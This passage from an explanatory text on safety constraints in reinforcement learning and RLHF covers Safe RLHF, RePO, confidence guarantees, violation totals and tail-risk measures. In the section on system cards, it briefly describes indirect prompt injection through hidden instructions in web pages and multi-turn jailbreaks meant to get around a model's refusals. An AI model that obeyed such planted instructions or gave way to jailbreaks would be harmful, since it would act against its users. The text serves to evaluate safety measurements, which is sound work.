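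A designer can remove the dependence on the mix by requiring the expected cost to stay within the budget from each starting situation separately. Any mixture of averages below 25 is also below 25, so a new shopping street could not push the overall average over the budget, provided the requirement covered the layouts the street creates. This requirement is stricter, and it may be impossible to meet if no policy can cross a crowded square with an expected cost below 25. The designer then has to exclude such squares from the service or admit that the budget does not hold there.

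### How Safe RLHF came to average over prompts

For a language model that answers single questions, the starting situation is the prompt. Safe RLHF, the method that trains a model to be helpful under a limit on harmfulness, began from a much stronger requirement than an average. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, first wrote the constraint as

$$C(x,y) \le 0 \quad \text{for every prompt } x \text{ and every response } y \text{ the model could give},$$

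where $C$ is the harmfulness score and anything above zero counts as harmful. They noted that reinforcement learning has no straightforward way to guarantee this for all possible responses. They therefore replaced it with

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi}\big[C(x,y)\big] + d \;\le\; 0,$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of training prompts. The $d$ in this formula is a safety margin that the developer adds, so a larger $d$ is stricter. In the notation of the earlier sections, the budget is $-d$.

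The scores can be negative because of how the cost model learns. Crowdworkers label each response as safe or unsafe and also rank pairs of responses by harmfulness. Dai and colleagues imagine a borderline response with a score of exactly zero, and they train the cost model to put unsafe responses above it and safe ones below. One part of the training objective treats

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-C}}$$

as the probability that a response is unsafe. A score of 5 corresponds to a probability of about 99.3%, and a score of −10 to about 0.005%. The correspondence is only rough, because the rankings also influence the scores.

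Averaging these scores lets very safe answers offset harmful ones. If a safe answer's score drops from −5 to −10, its estimated chance of harm falls only from 0.7% to 0.005%, but in the average that drop offsets another answer with a score of 5, which is almost certainly harmful. Dai and colleagues describe the margin $d$ as a control on the probability of harmful responses. A larger margin will usually mean fewer of them, but it does not guarantee any particular rate, because sufficiently negative scores on other prompts can make up the difference.

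The average also depends on the mix of prompts, which the developers chose. Dai and colleagues trained in three rounds and adjusted the prompts before each one. They combined prompts unrelated to safety, safety-related prompts that the model already handled, safety-related prompts that it did not, and, from the second round on, attacks their own researchers had devised. An expected cost of zero therefore refers to different prompts in the first round than in the third.

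The method made the model much safer on the prompts the researchers tested. Crowdworkers judged 53.08% of responses from the starting model, Alpaca-7B, to be harmful, but only 2.45% after the third round. The evaluation prompts covered 14 categories of harm and included a tenth of the researchers' attacks. Because these percentages count harmful responses, safe answers cannot offset harmful ones, whereas they can in the training constraint. Each percentage is still an average over one set of prompts, and the training covered only single questions, not longer conversations.

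### Safety compensation

Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*, call it "safety compensation" when harmless answers offset harmful ones. In their example, a model's answers to two prompts have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the model meets the expected-cost constraint even though the second answer is unsafe. They call such a model *expected safe*, and reserve *critically safe* for a model whose every answer to every prompt in the dataset has a cost of zero or less.

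Because costs can be negative, the bound for groups does not apply here. The second answer's cost is 5, and it could be as high as 10 without breaking the constraint.

To test whether this happens in training, Peng and colleagues selected three sets of prompts for Alpaca-7B. The model's average cost started above zero on the first set, close to zero on the second, and below zero on the third, even though nearly half of its answers on the third set were unsafe. They ran Safe RLHF and their own method, RePO, five times each on batches of 128 answers. On the prompts where the average already met the constraint, Safe RLHF made the model no safer. By the last steps of training, about a third of the answers in each batch were still unsafe, compared with a few under RePO. When the average is below the limit, the Lagrange multiplier falls and training concentrates on helpfulness.

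The finished models also met the cost limit on average while giving some unsafe answers. Peng and colleagues scored them on the test prompts of PKU-SafeRLHF, the dataset that came with Safe RLHF. After Safe RLHF, Alpaca-7B had an average cost of −12.50, far below the limit of zero, yet the same cost model rated 9.4% of its answers unsafe. For Llama3.2-3B, a smaller model from Meta, the average was −6.92 and 23.3% of the answers were unsafe. Both models are small and old by the standards of 2026, but safe answers can offset unsafe ones in the average for any model trained under this constraint if costs can be negative.

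### Removing the credit for harmless answers

RePO, short for rectified policy optimization, replaces each cost with its *rectified* value,

$$\{C\}^+ = \max(C, 0),$$

so that a safe answer counts as zero however safe it is. In the example, the rectified costs are 0 and 5 and their average is 2.5, which exceeds the limit of zero. Rectified costs are never negative, so a budget of zero on their average amounts to a ban on unsafe answers, as the previous section showed. Peng and colleagues use this equivalence to turn a rule about every answer back into a rule about an average, which reinforcement learning can handle.

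In each training step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It draws a batch of prompts, generates an answer to each, and scores the answers for helpfulness and cost.
2. It trains on the safe answers for helpfulness alone.
3. It trains on the unsafe answers for helpfulness minus a penalty $\lambda$ times the cost, and rescales the result so that a large penalty does not swamp the rest of the batch.
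4. It raises $\lambda$ in proportion to the batch's average rectified cost.

The penalty never falls, because the average rectified cost is never negative. A run of very harmless answers lowers the penalty for harmful ones under Safe RLHF but doesn't change it under RePO. Peng and colleagues also argue that the standard theory behind the Lagrangian method is likely to fail for such a strict rule. That theory usually assumes that some policy satisfies the constraint with a margin, which is impossible here because no policy can have an average rectified cost below zero.

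On the PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts, 96.08% of Alpaca-7B's answers were safe after training with RePO, compared with 90.58% after Safe RLHF. For Llama3.2-3B, the shares were 91.46% and 76.74%. The stricter rule did not make the models less helpful. RePO raised Alpaca-7B's average helpfulness score by 1.01 over the starting model, whereas Safe RLHF lowered it by 0.71. The Safe RLHF version of Alpaca-7B came from the first of Dai and colleagues' three rounds, so the Alpaca-7B figures do not compare RePO with the full procedure.

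These safety rates came from the same cost model used to train the system. As a check, Peng and colleagues had GPT-4o judge answers from versions of Alpaca-7B on 100 of the same test prompts and on four other prompt sets. The comparison included SACPO, which trains for helpfulness and safety one after the other under an expected-cost constraint. The table gives the share of answers GPT-4o judged safe.

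| Prompts | Before safety training | Safe RLHF | SACPO | RePO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU-SafeRLHF test prompts | 48.0% | 81.0% | 69.0% | 94.0% |
| Physical safety | 16.0% | 22.0% | 33.0% | 49.0% |
| Hateful speech | 19.8% | 42.7% | 63.5% | 66.7% |
| Controversial topics | 20.0% | 50.0% | 80.5% | 67.5% |
| Malicious instructions | 15.5% | 66.3% | 61.2% | 84.7% |
| All prompts together | 23.74% | 51.16% | 59.50% | 72.03% |

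On the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, GPT-4o judged 94% of RePO's answers safe, close to the cost model's 96%. On physical safety prompts, such as a request for a reason to hold soda in one's mouth for an hour to remove plaque, GPT-4o judged fewer than half of RePO's answers safe. The overall figure of 72% is an average over these particular sets, and hateful speech makes up about a third of the prompts. The ranking of the methods also varies by topic, since SACPO did better than RePO on controversial topics, although there were only 40 such prompts. A company that wants to use one of these models for health questions would learn more from the physical safety result than from the overall figure.

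#### Limits of the stricter rule

Although the formula covers every answer, the algorithm enforces it only approximately. The proof that the rectified problem is equivalent to a ban on unsafe answers lets the penalty grow without limit, but Peng and colleagues capped it at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama3.2-3B to keep training under control. With a finite penalty, an unsafe answer can still be helpful enough to outweigh the penalty. Unsafe answers also trade off against each other, since one answer with a cost of 10 adds as much to the average as ten answers with a cost of 1. The algorithm makes its estimates from batches, so prompts it never drew do not affect training directly, and the rule covers only prompts in the dataset.

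RePO's definition of "safe" also depends on the accuracy of the cost model. Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025) argue in *Certifiable Safe RLHF* that the way Safe RLHF trains this model can give harmless answers positive scores. If annotators rank $k$ responses to the same prompt, they produce up to $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons but only $k$ safety labels. A safe answer can be ranked slightly more harmful than other safe answers in so many comparisons that its score becomes positive. Pandit and colleagues construct an example with five responses. They also report that the model reacts to words more than to meaning. It scored a refusal to help someone get sensitive government information as unsafe, apparently because the refusal mentioned social engineering and called it "dangerous and unethical". RePO would penalize such a refusal but not a harmful answer that avoided the trigger words.

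Pandit and colleagues train their cost model on safety labels alone and report about 92% agreement with human judgements. They also use a rectified penalty, but they apply it to the average. Their penalty is zero unless the expected cost of all answers together exceeds the limit. For scores of −10 and 5 and a limit of zero, the order of the two operations decides the outcome:

$$\max\!\left(\frac{-10+5}{2},\,0\right) = 0, \qquad \frac{\max(-10,0)+\max(5,0)}{2} = 2.5.$$

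Only the right-hand version penalises the unsafe answer. Their cost model gives scores between 0 and 1, so a very safe answer cannot offset an unsafe one as much as the −10 does here, but the constraint still applies to an average. They state that their method enforces safety in expectation and not for each sample. They chose this because they expect a rule for every possible response to make training brittle. When a claim uses the word "rectified" or "certifiable", readers should therefore check whether the maximum is inside or outside the average.

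The plain expected-cost constraint also remains in use. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, apply it without retraining the language model. In the simplest version, the model writes several answers to a prompt, and the system picks the one with the highest value of helpfulness minus $\lambda$ times cost. The developer chooses one $\lambda$ for all prompts so that the average cost on a small calibration set meets the limit. Chittepu and colleagues warn that the calibration may be sensitive to differences between those prompts and the ones users send after deployment. As alternatives to the expected-cost constraint, they mention high-confidence Safe RLHF, which adds a statistical guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the distribution of costs.

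### Violation rates in system cards

AI companies publish safety results in *system cards*, the documents that accompany a new model. The cards usually report the share of test requests that the model handled safely. With a cost of 0 or 1 per request, the violation rate is the probability of a bad answer to a request drawn at random from the test set, so its meaning depends on which requests are in the set.

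Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated September 1, reports that the model answered 94.67% of clearly harmful requests without helping the harm along. That is for the model on its own, as developers can use it through the company's programming interface. On claude.ai, the company's consumer service, added instructions raised the rate to 99.53%. The violation rates are therefore 5.33% and 0.47%. (The model is no longer the newest, since Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced its successor in November.)

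These figures average over 16 areas of Anthropic's usage policy and seven languages, including English, Hindi and Korean. The test set contains only harmful requests, so 0.47% is not the share of all claude.ai answers that are harmful. Anthropic ran the tests without the monitoring it adds in production, and it graded strictly. Many of the answers it counted as failures discouraged drug use but included too much procedural detail.

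The failures were spread unevenly over the areas. On its own, the model did almost two percentage points worse than Claude Opus 5, an earlier Anthropic model, and most of that gap came from requests about illegal substances. If the 16 areas had equal weight, an average violation rate of 5.33% would allow a rate of up to 85% in one of them. The actual rates in the areas that Anthropic reports separately are far lower. For example, the model on its own gave a harmless answer to 99.30% of single requests about suicide and self-harm.

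That rate is much lower over a whole conversation. Anthropic also had another Claude model play users in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, and counted a conversation as a success only if Fable 5.1 responded appropriately throughout. The model succeeded in 60% of them on its own (±14 points) and in 94% on claude.ai (±7 points). Company experts wrote these scenarios to be difficult, so 60% is not an estimate of how often real people in distress get a good conversation. The comparison with 99.30% is also inexact, because the requests and the grading differ. But for a person who talks to the model for an hour at night, the conversation result is more relevant.

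Neither kind of rate describes a single user's risk. If 1,000 people each send 100 requests like those in the test, a violation rate of 0.47% means about 470 bad answers. If failures are independent, about 376 people get at least one. If failures depend entirely on what a person asks about, and each person keeps asking about the same thing, about five people get a bad answer every time and everyone else gets none. Both cases produce the same 0.47% violation rate. The count also leaves out people other than the user who may be in danger, such as the potential victim when someone asks for help with targeted violence.

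The main safety tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use difficult conversations from real use, chosen because earlier models had not handled them well. OpenAI warns that the error rates are not representative of average traffic. Multiplying such a rate by the number of daily requests would probably overstate how many bad answers users receive. The company reports results for users under 18 separately, in six categories such as self-harm and eating disorders, and repeats the warning for them. These separate results are useful to a parent, even though they do not show how often a teenager will get a bad answer.

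OpenAI reports two kinds of rate for attacks on the model. The first is an average per attempt, which it uses for indirect prompt injection, where hidden instructions in a web page or document try to take over the model. In its tests, the share of attempts that the model resisted rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If attempts succeed independently at the remaining rate of 0.21%, someone whose assistant encounters 100 of them has a 19% chance that at least one succeeds. The second is for jailbreaks, which are prompts that try to get around a model's refusals over several turns. Here OpenAI counts the model as successful only if it resists all $n$ attempts that an attacker makes. This standard gets harder to meet as $n$ grows and, unlike an average per attempt, shows what a persistent attacker can achieve.

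## Reading "high confidence" and "safe in every episode"

Some developers attach a confidence level, such as 99%, to an expected-cost budget, and some describe a system as safe in every episode. In the research literature, both claims usually concern the average cost across runs, although they sound like promises about single runs.

### What the probability covers

Suppose a developer reports that a delivery robot meets its budget of 25 with 99% probability. This could mean either of two things:

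$$P(C \le 25) \ge 0.99 \qquad \text{or} \qquad P\big(J_C(\pi) \le 25\big) \ge 0.99.$$

The left-hand formula allows at most one trip in a hundred to cost more than 25. In the right-hand formula, the probability is over training runs. Training depends on chance, for example on which data the developer happened to collect, so the finished policy $\pi$ is random. If the developer repeated the whole process many times, at least 99% of the resulting policies would have an average cost within 25. Guarantees in safe reinforcement learning usually take the right-hand form.

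High confidence in a policy's expected cost does not mean that every episode is safe. The robot that takes the fast route on one trip in four has an expected cost of exactly 25. Someone who knew all the probabilities could be 100% confident of that, but a quarter of the robot's trips would still have a cost of 100.

If the 99% confidence refers to training and an operator copies one policy to 1,000 robots, there is at least a 99% probability that all 1,000 have a policy that meets the budget. Otherwise none of them does, so the operator should not expect ten bad robots.

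Vignola and colleagues prove a guarantee of this form for systems that learn while acting in the real world. In their example, a car has to reach a goal without hitting tyres, but the algorithm does not know exactly how the car responds to its controls. It draws many random models of how the car might move, and accepts a policy only if the expected cost stays within a slightly tightened budget under every model. The guarantee can fail if none of the models is close to the real car, or if noisy driving data lead the algorithm to misjudge which models are still plausible. Each has a probability of at most $\delta$, so the guarantee holds with probability at least $1-2\delta$. They state that this probability is "over the randomness of learning and model sampling", and that it applies to the expected-cost constraint.

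They also tested the method on a remote-controlled race car, with the kinetic energy lost in collisions as the cost. Averaged over three training runs, the car's cost stayed within its limit, while a simpler version of the method had higher costs during training. The proof does not cover this test, because the method used a set of neural networks instead of the statistical models the theorem assumes.

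Combined with Markov's inequality, a confidence level also limits the risk on a single trip. With 99% confidence that the expected cost is at most 25, the chance that a trip costs 250 or more is at most 1% + 10% = 11%, counting the randomness of both training and the trip. Raising the confidence to 99.9% only lowers the bound to 10.1%, because 10 points of it come from the budget.

### A safety test for language models

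*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* adds a statistical test to Safe RLHF, which limits a language model's average harmfulness score. The test follows the *Seldonian framework*, which Philip Thomas and colleagues introduced in 2019 for algorithms that must meet a requirement with a stated probability. Here the requirement is

$$P\big(\mathbb{E}[C(x,y)] \le \tau\big) \ge 1-\delta,$$

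where $C(x,y)$ is the harmfulness score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\tau$ is the highest acceptable average. The method, high-confidence Safe RLHF, works as follows:

1. The developer splits the prompts into a training set and a set held back for the test.
2. Training produces a candidate model under a constraint that is stricter than the real one. The average cost plus a multiple of the standard deviation must not exceed $\tau$. The multiple is deliberately large, because training checks the constraint again and again on the same data, which makes a candidate look safer than it is.
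3. The candidate answers the held-back prompts, and the cost model scores the $m$ answers. From their average $\bar{C}$ and standard deviation $s$, the developer calculates an upper bound on the true average, $U = \bar{C} + t\,s/\sqrt{m}$. The constant $t$ depends on the confidence level and is about 1.28 for 90% and a large sample.
4. If $U$ is at most $\tau$, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

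Suppose $\tau$ is zero and 1,000 answers have an average cost of −1 with a standard deviation of 10. The upper bound is about −0.6, so the candidate passes with 90% confidence. But if the scores follow a bell curve, 46% of the answers have a cost above zero, which is the cost model's threshold for harm. With 100,000 answers, the developer could be almost certain that the average is below zero, but about 46% of the answers would still have a cost above zero, because more data reduces the uncertainty about the average and does not change how much the answers vary.

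With only 100 answers, the same average and standard deviation give an upper bound of about +0.3, so the algorithm returns "No Solution Found". That result can mean either that the candidate is unsafe or that the test was too small. It counts mathematically as a safe outcome because the algorithm has released nothing. A developer who then falls back on an older model has no guarantee for that model.

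The actual results were much better than in this example. The researchers trained three small models, and the cost model rated 97% to 99% of their answers safe. Even so, a method described with the phrase "high-confidence safety" produced one to three answers in every hundred that the cost model rated unsafe.

To check the guarantee, the researchers ran the whole procedure 30 times on resampled data with $\delta = 0.1$. No run returned a model whose average cost exceeded the limit on a large separate set of prompts. This is consistent with the promised failure rate of at most 10%, but all 30 candidates also passed the safety test, so the experiment didn't show that the test can reject an unsafe one. In a single run at each of five limits, from 0 down to −12, high-confidence Safe RLHF met all five, while ordinary Safe RLHF missed the two strictest.

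#### Where the guarantee can fail

The cost scores may not have a meaningful zero. The high-confidence version drops the safety labels that set the zero point in ordinary Safe RLHF and learns only from comparisons of which answer is more harmful. Adding 5 to every score would leave every comparison unchanged, so the data do not determine where zero lies. This makes it hard to interpret a 90% guarantee that the average is below zero, or a count of answers above zero.

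The bound in step 3 also assumes that the sample average follows a bell curve, which is a good approximation for large samples unless rare, extreme costs matter. Suppose one answer in 10,000 has a cost of 20,000 and every other answer has a cost of −1. The true average is about +1, so the model is over the limit. But a test of 1,000 answers has a 90% chance of containing no extreme ones, in which case the model would pass. The researchers mention Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative that does not need the bell curve. It requires a known range for the scores, and in this example the range would be so wide that the model would fail.

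The third limit, which the researchers state themselves, is that the guarantee assumes users send the same mix of prompts after release as in the test. That assumption could fail if harmful prompts become more common or if users reword them to get past the model's refusals.

The number of candidates the developer tested also matters. A model slightly over the limit has up to a 10% chance of passing each test. If the developer retrains and retests after each failure, the chance that at least one of ten such candidates passes is up to 65%, even with fresh prompts for every test.

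### Violations that cancel out

A system that learns in the real world can do harm before training ends. Researchers measure this by adding up, over all training episodes, how far each policy's expected cost is from the budget. If $\pi_k$ is the policy in episode $k$ and there are $K$ episodes, they use one of two totals:

$$\text{weak total} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad \text{strong total} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\max\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d,\; 0\big).$$

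In the weak total, a policy below the budget offsets one above it. In the strong total, only the overshoots count.

Suppose the budget is 25 and training alternates between policies with expected costs of 45 and 5. The first is 20 over budget and the second is 20 under, so the weak total returns to zero after every pair of episodes. The strong total grows by 20 with each pair and reaches 10,000 after 1,000 episodes.

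Müller, Ramponi and colleagues (2023), in *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, argue that such behaviour is not safe in practice. Stradi, Marchesi and colleagues (2024), in *Optimal Strong Regret and Violation in Constrained MDPs via Policy Optimization*, give the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for crashes in some episodes by driving more cautiously in others.

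Even so, most guarantees for Lagrangian methods concern the weak total. The reason lies in the multiplier $\lambda$, which never drops below zero. With step size $\alpha$, adding up its updates over all $K$ episodes gives

$$\lambda_{K+1} \ge \lambda_1 + \alpha\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(J_C(\pi_k) - d\big), \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad \text{weak total} \le \frac{\lambda_{K+1} - \lambda_1}{\alpha}.$$

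Any method that keeps the multiplier from growing too large also keeps the weak total small. The strong total can still keep growing, because the multiplier can swing up and down forever. In the earlier example, where training kept switching between two routes, each cycle of four updates adds zero to the weak total and 75 to the strong total.

#### What the newer algorithms prove

Several algorithms since 2023 limit the strong total. Müller, Ramponi and colleagues add a penalty that grows with the square of the overshoot. Their algorithm must start with a policy that is already safe by some margin, such as driving a race car slowly and well inside the track. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) removes this requirement. Its algorithm rewards randomness in the policy and pulls the multiplier towards zero, which damps the swings. Stradi and colleagues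 instead switch the multiplier between zero and a fixed maximum, depending on whether the estimated cost is over the limit.

Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, combine damping with a safety margin. The algorithm targets a cost below the budget at first, when it has the least data, and shrinks the margin as it gathers more.

The table shows how fast the proven limits grow with the number of training episodes $K$, leaving out constants and logarithms. The lost reward is the total shortfall against the best policy within the budget, and good episodes cannot offset bad ones here either.

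| Algorithm | Strong total | Lost reward | Needs a known safe policy | Proof that the policy settles down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2023 | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | yes | no |
| Müller and colleagues, 2024 | $K^{0.93}$ | $K^{0.93}$ | no | yes |
| Stradi and colleagues, 2024 | $\sqrt{K}$ | $\sqrt{K}$ | no | no |
| Zuo and colleagues, 2026 | nearly constant | $K^{5/6}$ | no | yes |

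All these totals grow more slowly than $K$, so the average overshoot per episode shrinks towards zero, but at very different rates. After a million episodes, $\sqrt{K}/K$ is 0.001, while $K^{0.93}/K$ is still 0.38. The second ratio would reach 0.1 only after about 200 trillion episodes. Müller and colleagues found that their 2024 algorithm did better than this in simulations, with settings they chose by experiment.

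Those simulations also show why the choice of total matters. On a small random problem with five states and five actions, the standard Lagrangian method kept violating the constraint for as long as it ran. Changing the learning rate made the swings faster or slower but no smaller. Yet the standard method scored better than the new one by the weak total, so a developer who compared only that number would have chosen the standard method.

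A "nearly constant" total violation can still be very large. In their proof, Zuo and colleagues allow the worst possible violation in every episode of an early phase, and the length of that phase grows with the ninth power of the number of steps per episode. For the five-step episodes in their experiments, that factor alone is about two million. They also reduced the safety margin by a factor of 100,000 in the experiments because the theoretical one was too cautious. The near-zero violations they measured are therefore encouraging for the method, but they do not test the theorem under its own settings.

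A strong total also limits how many policies can be far over budget. If the total is $V$, at most $V/\varepsilon$ episodes can have an expected cost that exceeds the budget by $\varepsilon$ or more. In the alternating example, the strong total is 10,000, so at most 500 of the 1,000 episodes can be over by 20 or more, and exactly 500 are. Because the strong total is computed from expected costs, single training trips can go far over budget even when it is zero.

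### "Episode-wise safety"

Some algorithms aim for a strong total of exactly zero. Kitamura, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) call this *episode-wise* safety in *Provably Efficient RL under Episode-Wise Safety in Constrained MDPs*. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every policy the algorithm uses during training meets the constraint. The constraint applies to the policy's expected total, as they state in their summary.

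The algorithm needs a policy that is known to be safe by some margin. Before each episode, it makes a deliberately pessimistic estimate of how safe other policies are, then searches for the one that gives safety the least extra weight and still counts as safe under that estimate. If even the most cautious candidate fails, it uses the known safe policy. The proof shows that this is rare once the algorithm has enough data. The guaranteed limit on lost reward is roughly inversely proportional to the margin, so learning can lose more reward when the starting policy is only barely safe.

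The known safe policy is essential. Müller and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that an algorithm with no prior knowledge cannot avoid all violations, because it cannot know that an action is unsafe without trying it. They therefore guarantee approximate safety in most episodes. Vignola and colleagues guarantee safety in every episode, but they too assume a safe starting policy.

The name "episode-wise" suggests a cap on each run, and so does Kitamura and colleagues' motivating example, in which a drone can tolerate a short burst of high energy use but not a flat battery. Suppose the battery holds 100 units, and a policy needs 60 units on 95% of flights and 120 on the other 5%. The average is 63, so the policy meets an expected-energy limit of 100 and counts as safe in every episode, even though one flight in twenty runs out of power.

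In this theory, the algorithm also typically uses each policy for only one episode before updating it. A policy's expected cost is an average over many possible flights, and the one that actually happens can have a far higher cost. Over thousands of training episodes, the high and low costs largely even out, so the operator can expect the average cost over the whole training period to be near or below the limit.

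### How to read such a claim

Three questions are enough to interpret most claims like "With 99% confidence, the robot stays within its cost limit of 25 in every training episode."

1. *What is random?* The 99% may cover the training data, the models that an algorithm drew, the test prompts or the episode itself. If it covers data, the reader should also ask how many attempts the developer made.
2. *What does the limit apply to?* In formulas, $\mathbb{E}$, $J_C$ and $V^\pi$ usually mark an average over episodes, while a cap on each run applies to the realised cost $C$. A claim about single runs that rests on data normally needs two numbers, as in "with 99% confidence, at most 1% of trips cost more than 25". Vignola and colleagues describe a method of this type, scenario optimisation, in which a high confidence over the sampled scenarios goes with a small probability of violating the constraint.
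3. *Which episodes does it cover?* It may cover every training episode, most of them, their average, or only runs of the finished policy. It also assumes a particular start distribution.

If the statement about the robot rests on a theorem like that of Kitamura and colleagues, the 99% refers to randomness in the training data, the limit applies to each policy's expected cost, and the episodes are those of training. The robot could incur a cost of 100 on a quarter of its training trips without contradicting the statement. The statement also doesn't cover trips the robot makes after training, on streets where it never trained.

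## Choosing a risk measure that matches the promise

A limit of 25 on the average cost may not be the right constraint. A customer who asks for a safe delivery robot may want bad trips to be rare, bad trips to be mild, or every trip to stay under a limit. Each of these is a different constraint on $C$, the realised cost of a trip, and a policy can meet one while failing another.

The table applies five constraints to policies A, B and C from the earlier section. A costs 20 on every trip, B costs 100 on a fifth of trips, and C costs 1,000 on one trip in fifty. The other trips under B and C cost nothing.

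| What the customer wants | Constraint | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trips cost at most 25 on average | $\mathbb{E}[C] \le 25$ | 20, meets | 20, meets | 20, meets |
| At most 10% of trips cost more than 25 | $P(C > 25) \le 0.1$ | 0%, meets | 20%, fails | 2%, meets |
| At least 90% of trips cost 25 or less | 90% VaR $\le 25$ | 20, meets | 100, fails | 0, meets |
| The worst 10% of trips cost at most 25 on average | CVaR 0.1 $\le 25$ | 20, meets | 100, fails | 200, fails |
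| Every trip costs at most 25 | $P(C \le 25) = 1$ | 20 at most, meets | up to 100, fails | up to 1,000, fails |

C is safer than B by exceedance probability and VaR, but B is safer by CVaR and highest cost. For every trip that costs 1,000 under C, ten trips cost 100 under B, so the right ranking depends on which of those is worse. Deciding that requires knowing what the cost stands for.

None of these measures corrects a badly designed cost. They all start from the total cost of a trip, and Eckel and colleagues object that this total equates rare severe events with frequent mild ones. In their example, two robots move along the edge of a forbidden zone and have similar totals, but one spends up to eight steps in a row inside the zone and the other at most three. A designer who cares about this difference has to build it into the cost, for instance by assigning a higher cost to each consecutive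 step inside the zone.

### Making bad trips rare

A chance constraint limits how often something happens:

$$P(C > 25) \le \delta.$$

The event can also be simpler, such as entering an unsafe state at any point in the trip. Value at risk expresses the same requirement as a cost level. The 90% VaR is the lowest level that at least 90% of trips do not exceed,

$$\text{VaR}_{90\%}(C) = \min\{x : P(C \le x) \ge 0.9\}.$$

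Requiring a 90% VaR of at most 25 is therefore the same as allowing at most 10% of trips to cost more than 25, so the two constraints have the same results in the table.

Training can handle a probability much as it handles an average cost, with a Lagrange multiplier that rises while too many trips are unsafe. It also needs the gradient of that probability. Mestres and colleagues give a general formula, which in this case becomes

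$$\nabla P(\text{safe}) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{\text{safe}\}\sum_t \nabla \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t)\Big].$$

In effect, training makes the actions from safe episodes more likely. The signal is noisy because every action in an episode gets the same yes-or-no grade. Chen and colleagues reduce the noise by replacing part of that grade with an estimate of the chance that the robot stays safe from the next step to the end. Chemingui and colleagues describe another option, constraining the average of a smooth curve $h(C)$ that rises around the limit. This is easier to train on, but the average only approximates a probability.

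Wachi and colleagues report that most earlier work avoids the chance constraint and relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Chen and colleagues tested using it directly in a simulated moon landing. The spacecraft had to keep its speed below 0.9 throughout, and the target was for 95% of landings to comply. With no constraint, 84.3% did. A limit on the cumulative cost raised this to 89.0%. With the chance constraint, 93.3% complied using their simpler gradient and 95.3% using the less noisy one, which also earned nearly as much reward as the unconstrained system.

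The pattern was similar in Safety Gym. On a goal task with a simulated car, the cumulative limit gave a return of 7.9 and a safety rate of 89.4%, while the chance constraint gave 14.6 and 99.1%. With a simpler robot, the cumulative limit gave 5.6 and 89.4%, and the chance constraint gave 6.8 and 94.3%. The unconstrained versions earned more on both tasks but were safe only about 80% of the time. These results favour the chance constraint, but the two methods also used different training algorithms. Results also varied widely between runs. On the car task, the cumulative method's safety rate had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points.

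The loss of return can be large when the risky behaviour earns the higher return. The robot described earlier has a fast route (cost 100, return 10) and a safe route (cost 0, return 1). An average cost budget of 25 lets it take the fast route on a quarter of trips, for an average return of 3.25. If at most 10% of trips may cost more than 25, the best average return is 1.9.

Neither a chance constraint nor VaR limits how bad the remaining trips are. If the bad trips under policy C cost a million instead of 1,000, its exceedance probability would still be 2% and its 90% VaR would still be 0. During training, once a trip's cost has passed 25, further violations on that trip add no penalty, so a robot that has already hit several things has no incentive to slow down.

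Chemingui and colleagues deliberately accept this. They divide each episode's cost by the limit and cap the result at 1, so every overshoot counts as equally catastrophic. That suits a limit where any breach is a disaster, such as a drone's battery running out in flight, but not a limit on injuries, where a larger overshoot means more people hurt.

### Making bad trips mild

If the severity of bad trips matters, CVaR is a better fit. CVaR at level $\alpha$ is the average cost of the worst share $\alpha$ of trips,

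$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} Q(q)\,dq,$$

where $Q(q)$ is the VaR at level $q$. Under policy C, the worst 10% of trips consists of the 2% that cost 1,000 and another 8% that cost nothing, so CVaR 0.1 is 200.

Suppose costs are never negative and CVaR 0.1 is at most 25. The worst 10% of trips then contribute at most 2.5 to the overall average, so for thresholds above 25, Markov's inequality applies with 2.5 in place of 25. At most 2.5% of trips can cost 100 or more, and at most 0.25% can cost 1,000 or more. Both bounds are ten times tighter than under an average budget of 25. An average budget, however, constrains CVaR only weakly. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, prove that limiting the average to $\beta$ guarantees only that CVaR at level $\epsilon$ is at most about $\beta/\epsilon$. For a budget of 25 and the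 worst 10% of trips, that bound is 250.

Their training method works as follows:

1. A neural network learns to predict the whole range of costs that could follow an action, rather than one expected value.
2. The method estimates CVaR by averaging predictions from the top of that range.
3. The policy learns to earn reward minus $\lambda$ times the estimated CVaR.
4. After recent episodes with actual costs $W$, the method updates the multiplier by $\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\text{CVaR}_\epsilon(W) - \beta)\big)$, where $\eta$ is a step size.

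Step 4 uses actual costs so that errors in the network's predictions do not distort the penalty. In this step, CVaR can also raise the penalty on a policy whose average cost is within the budget. For policy C, an update based on the average changes $\lambda$ in proportion to 20 − 25 = −5, so the penalty falls. An update based on CVaR 0.1 changes it in proportion to 200 − 25 = 175, so the penalty rises.

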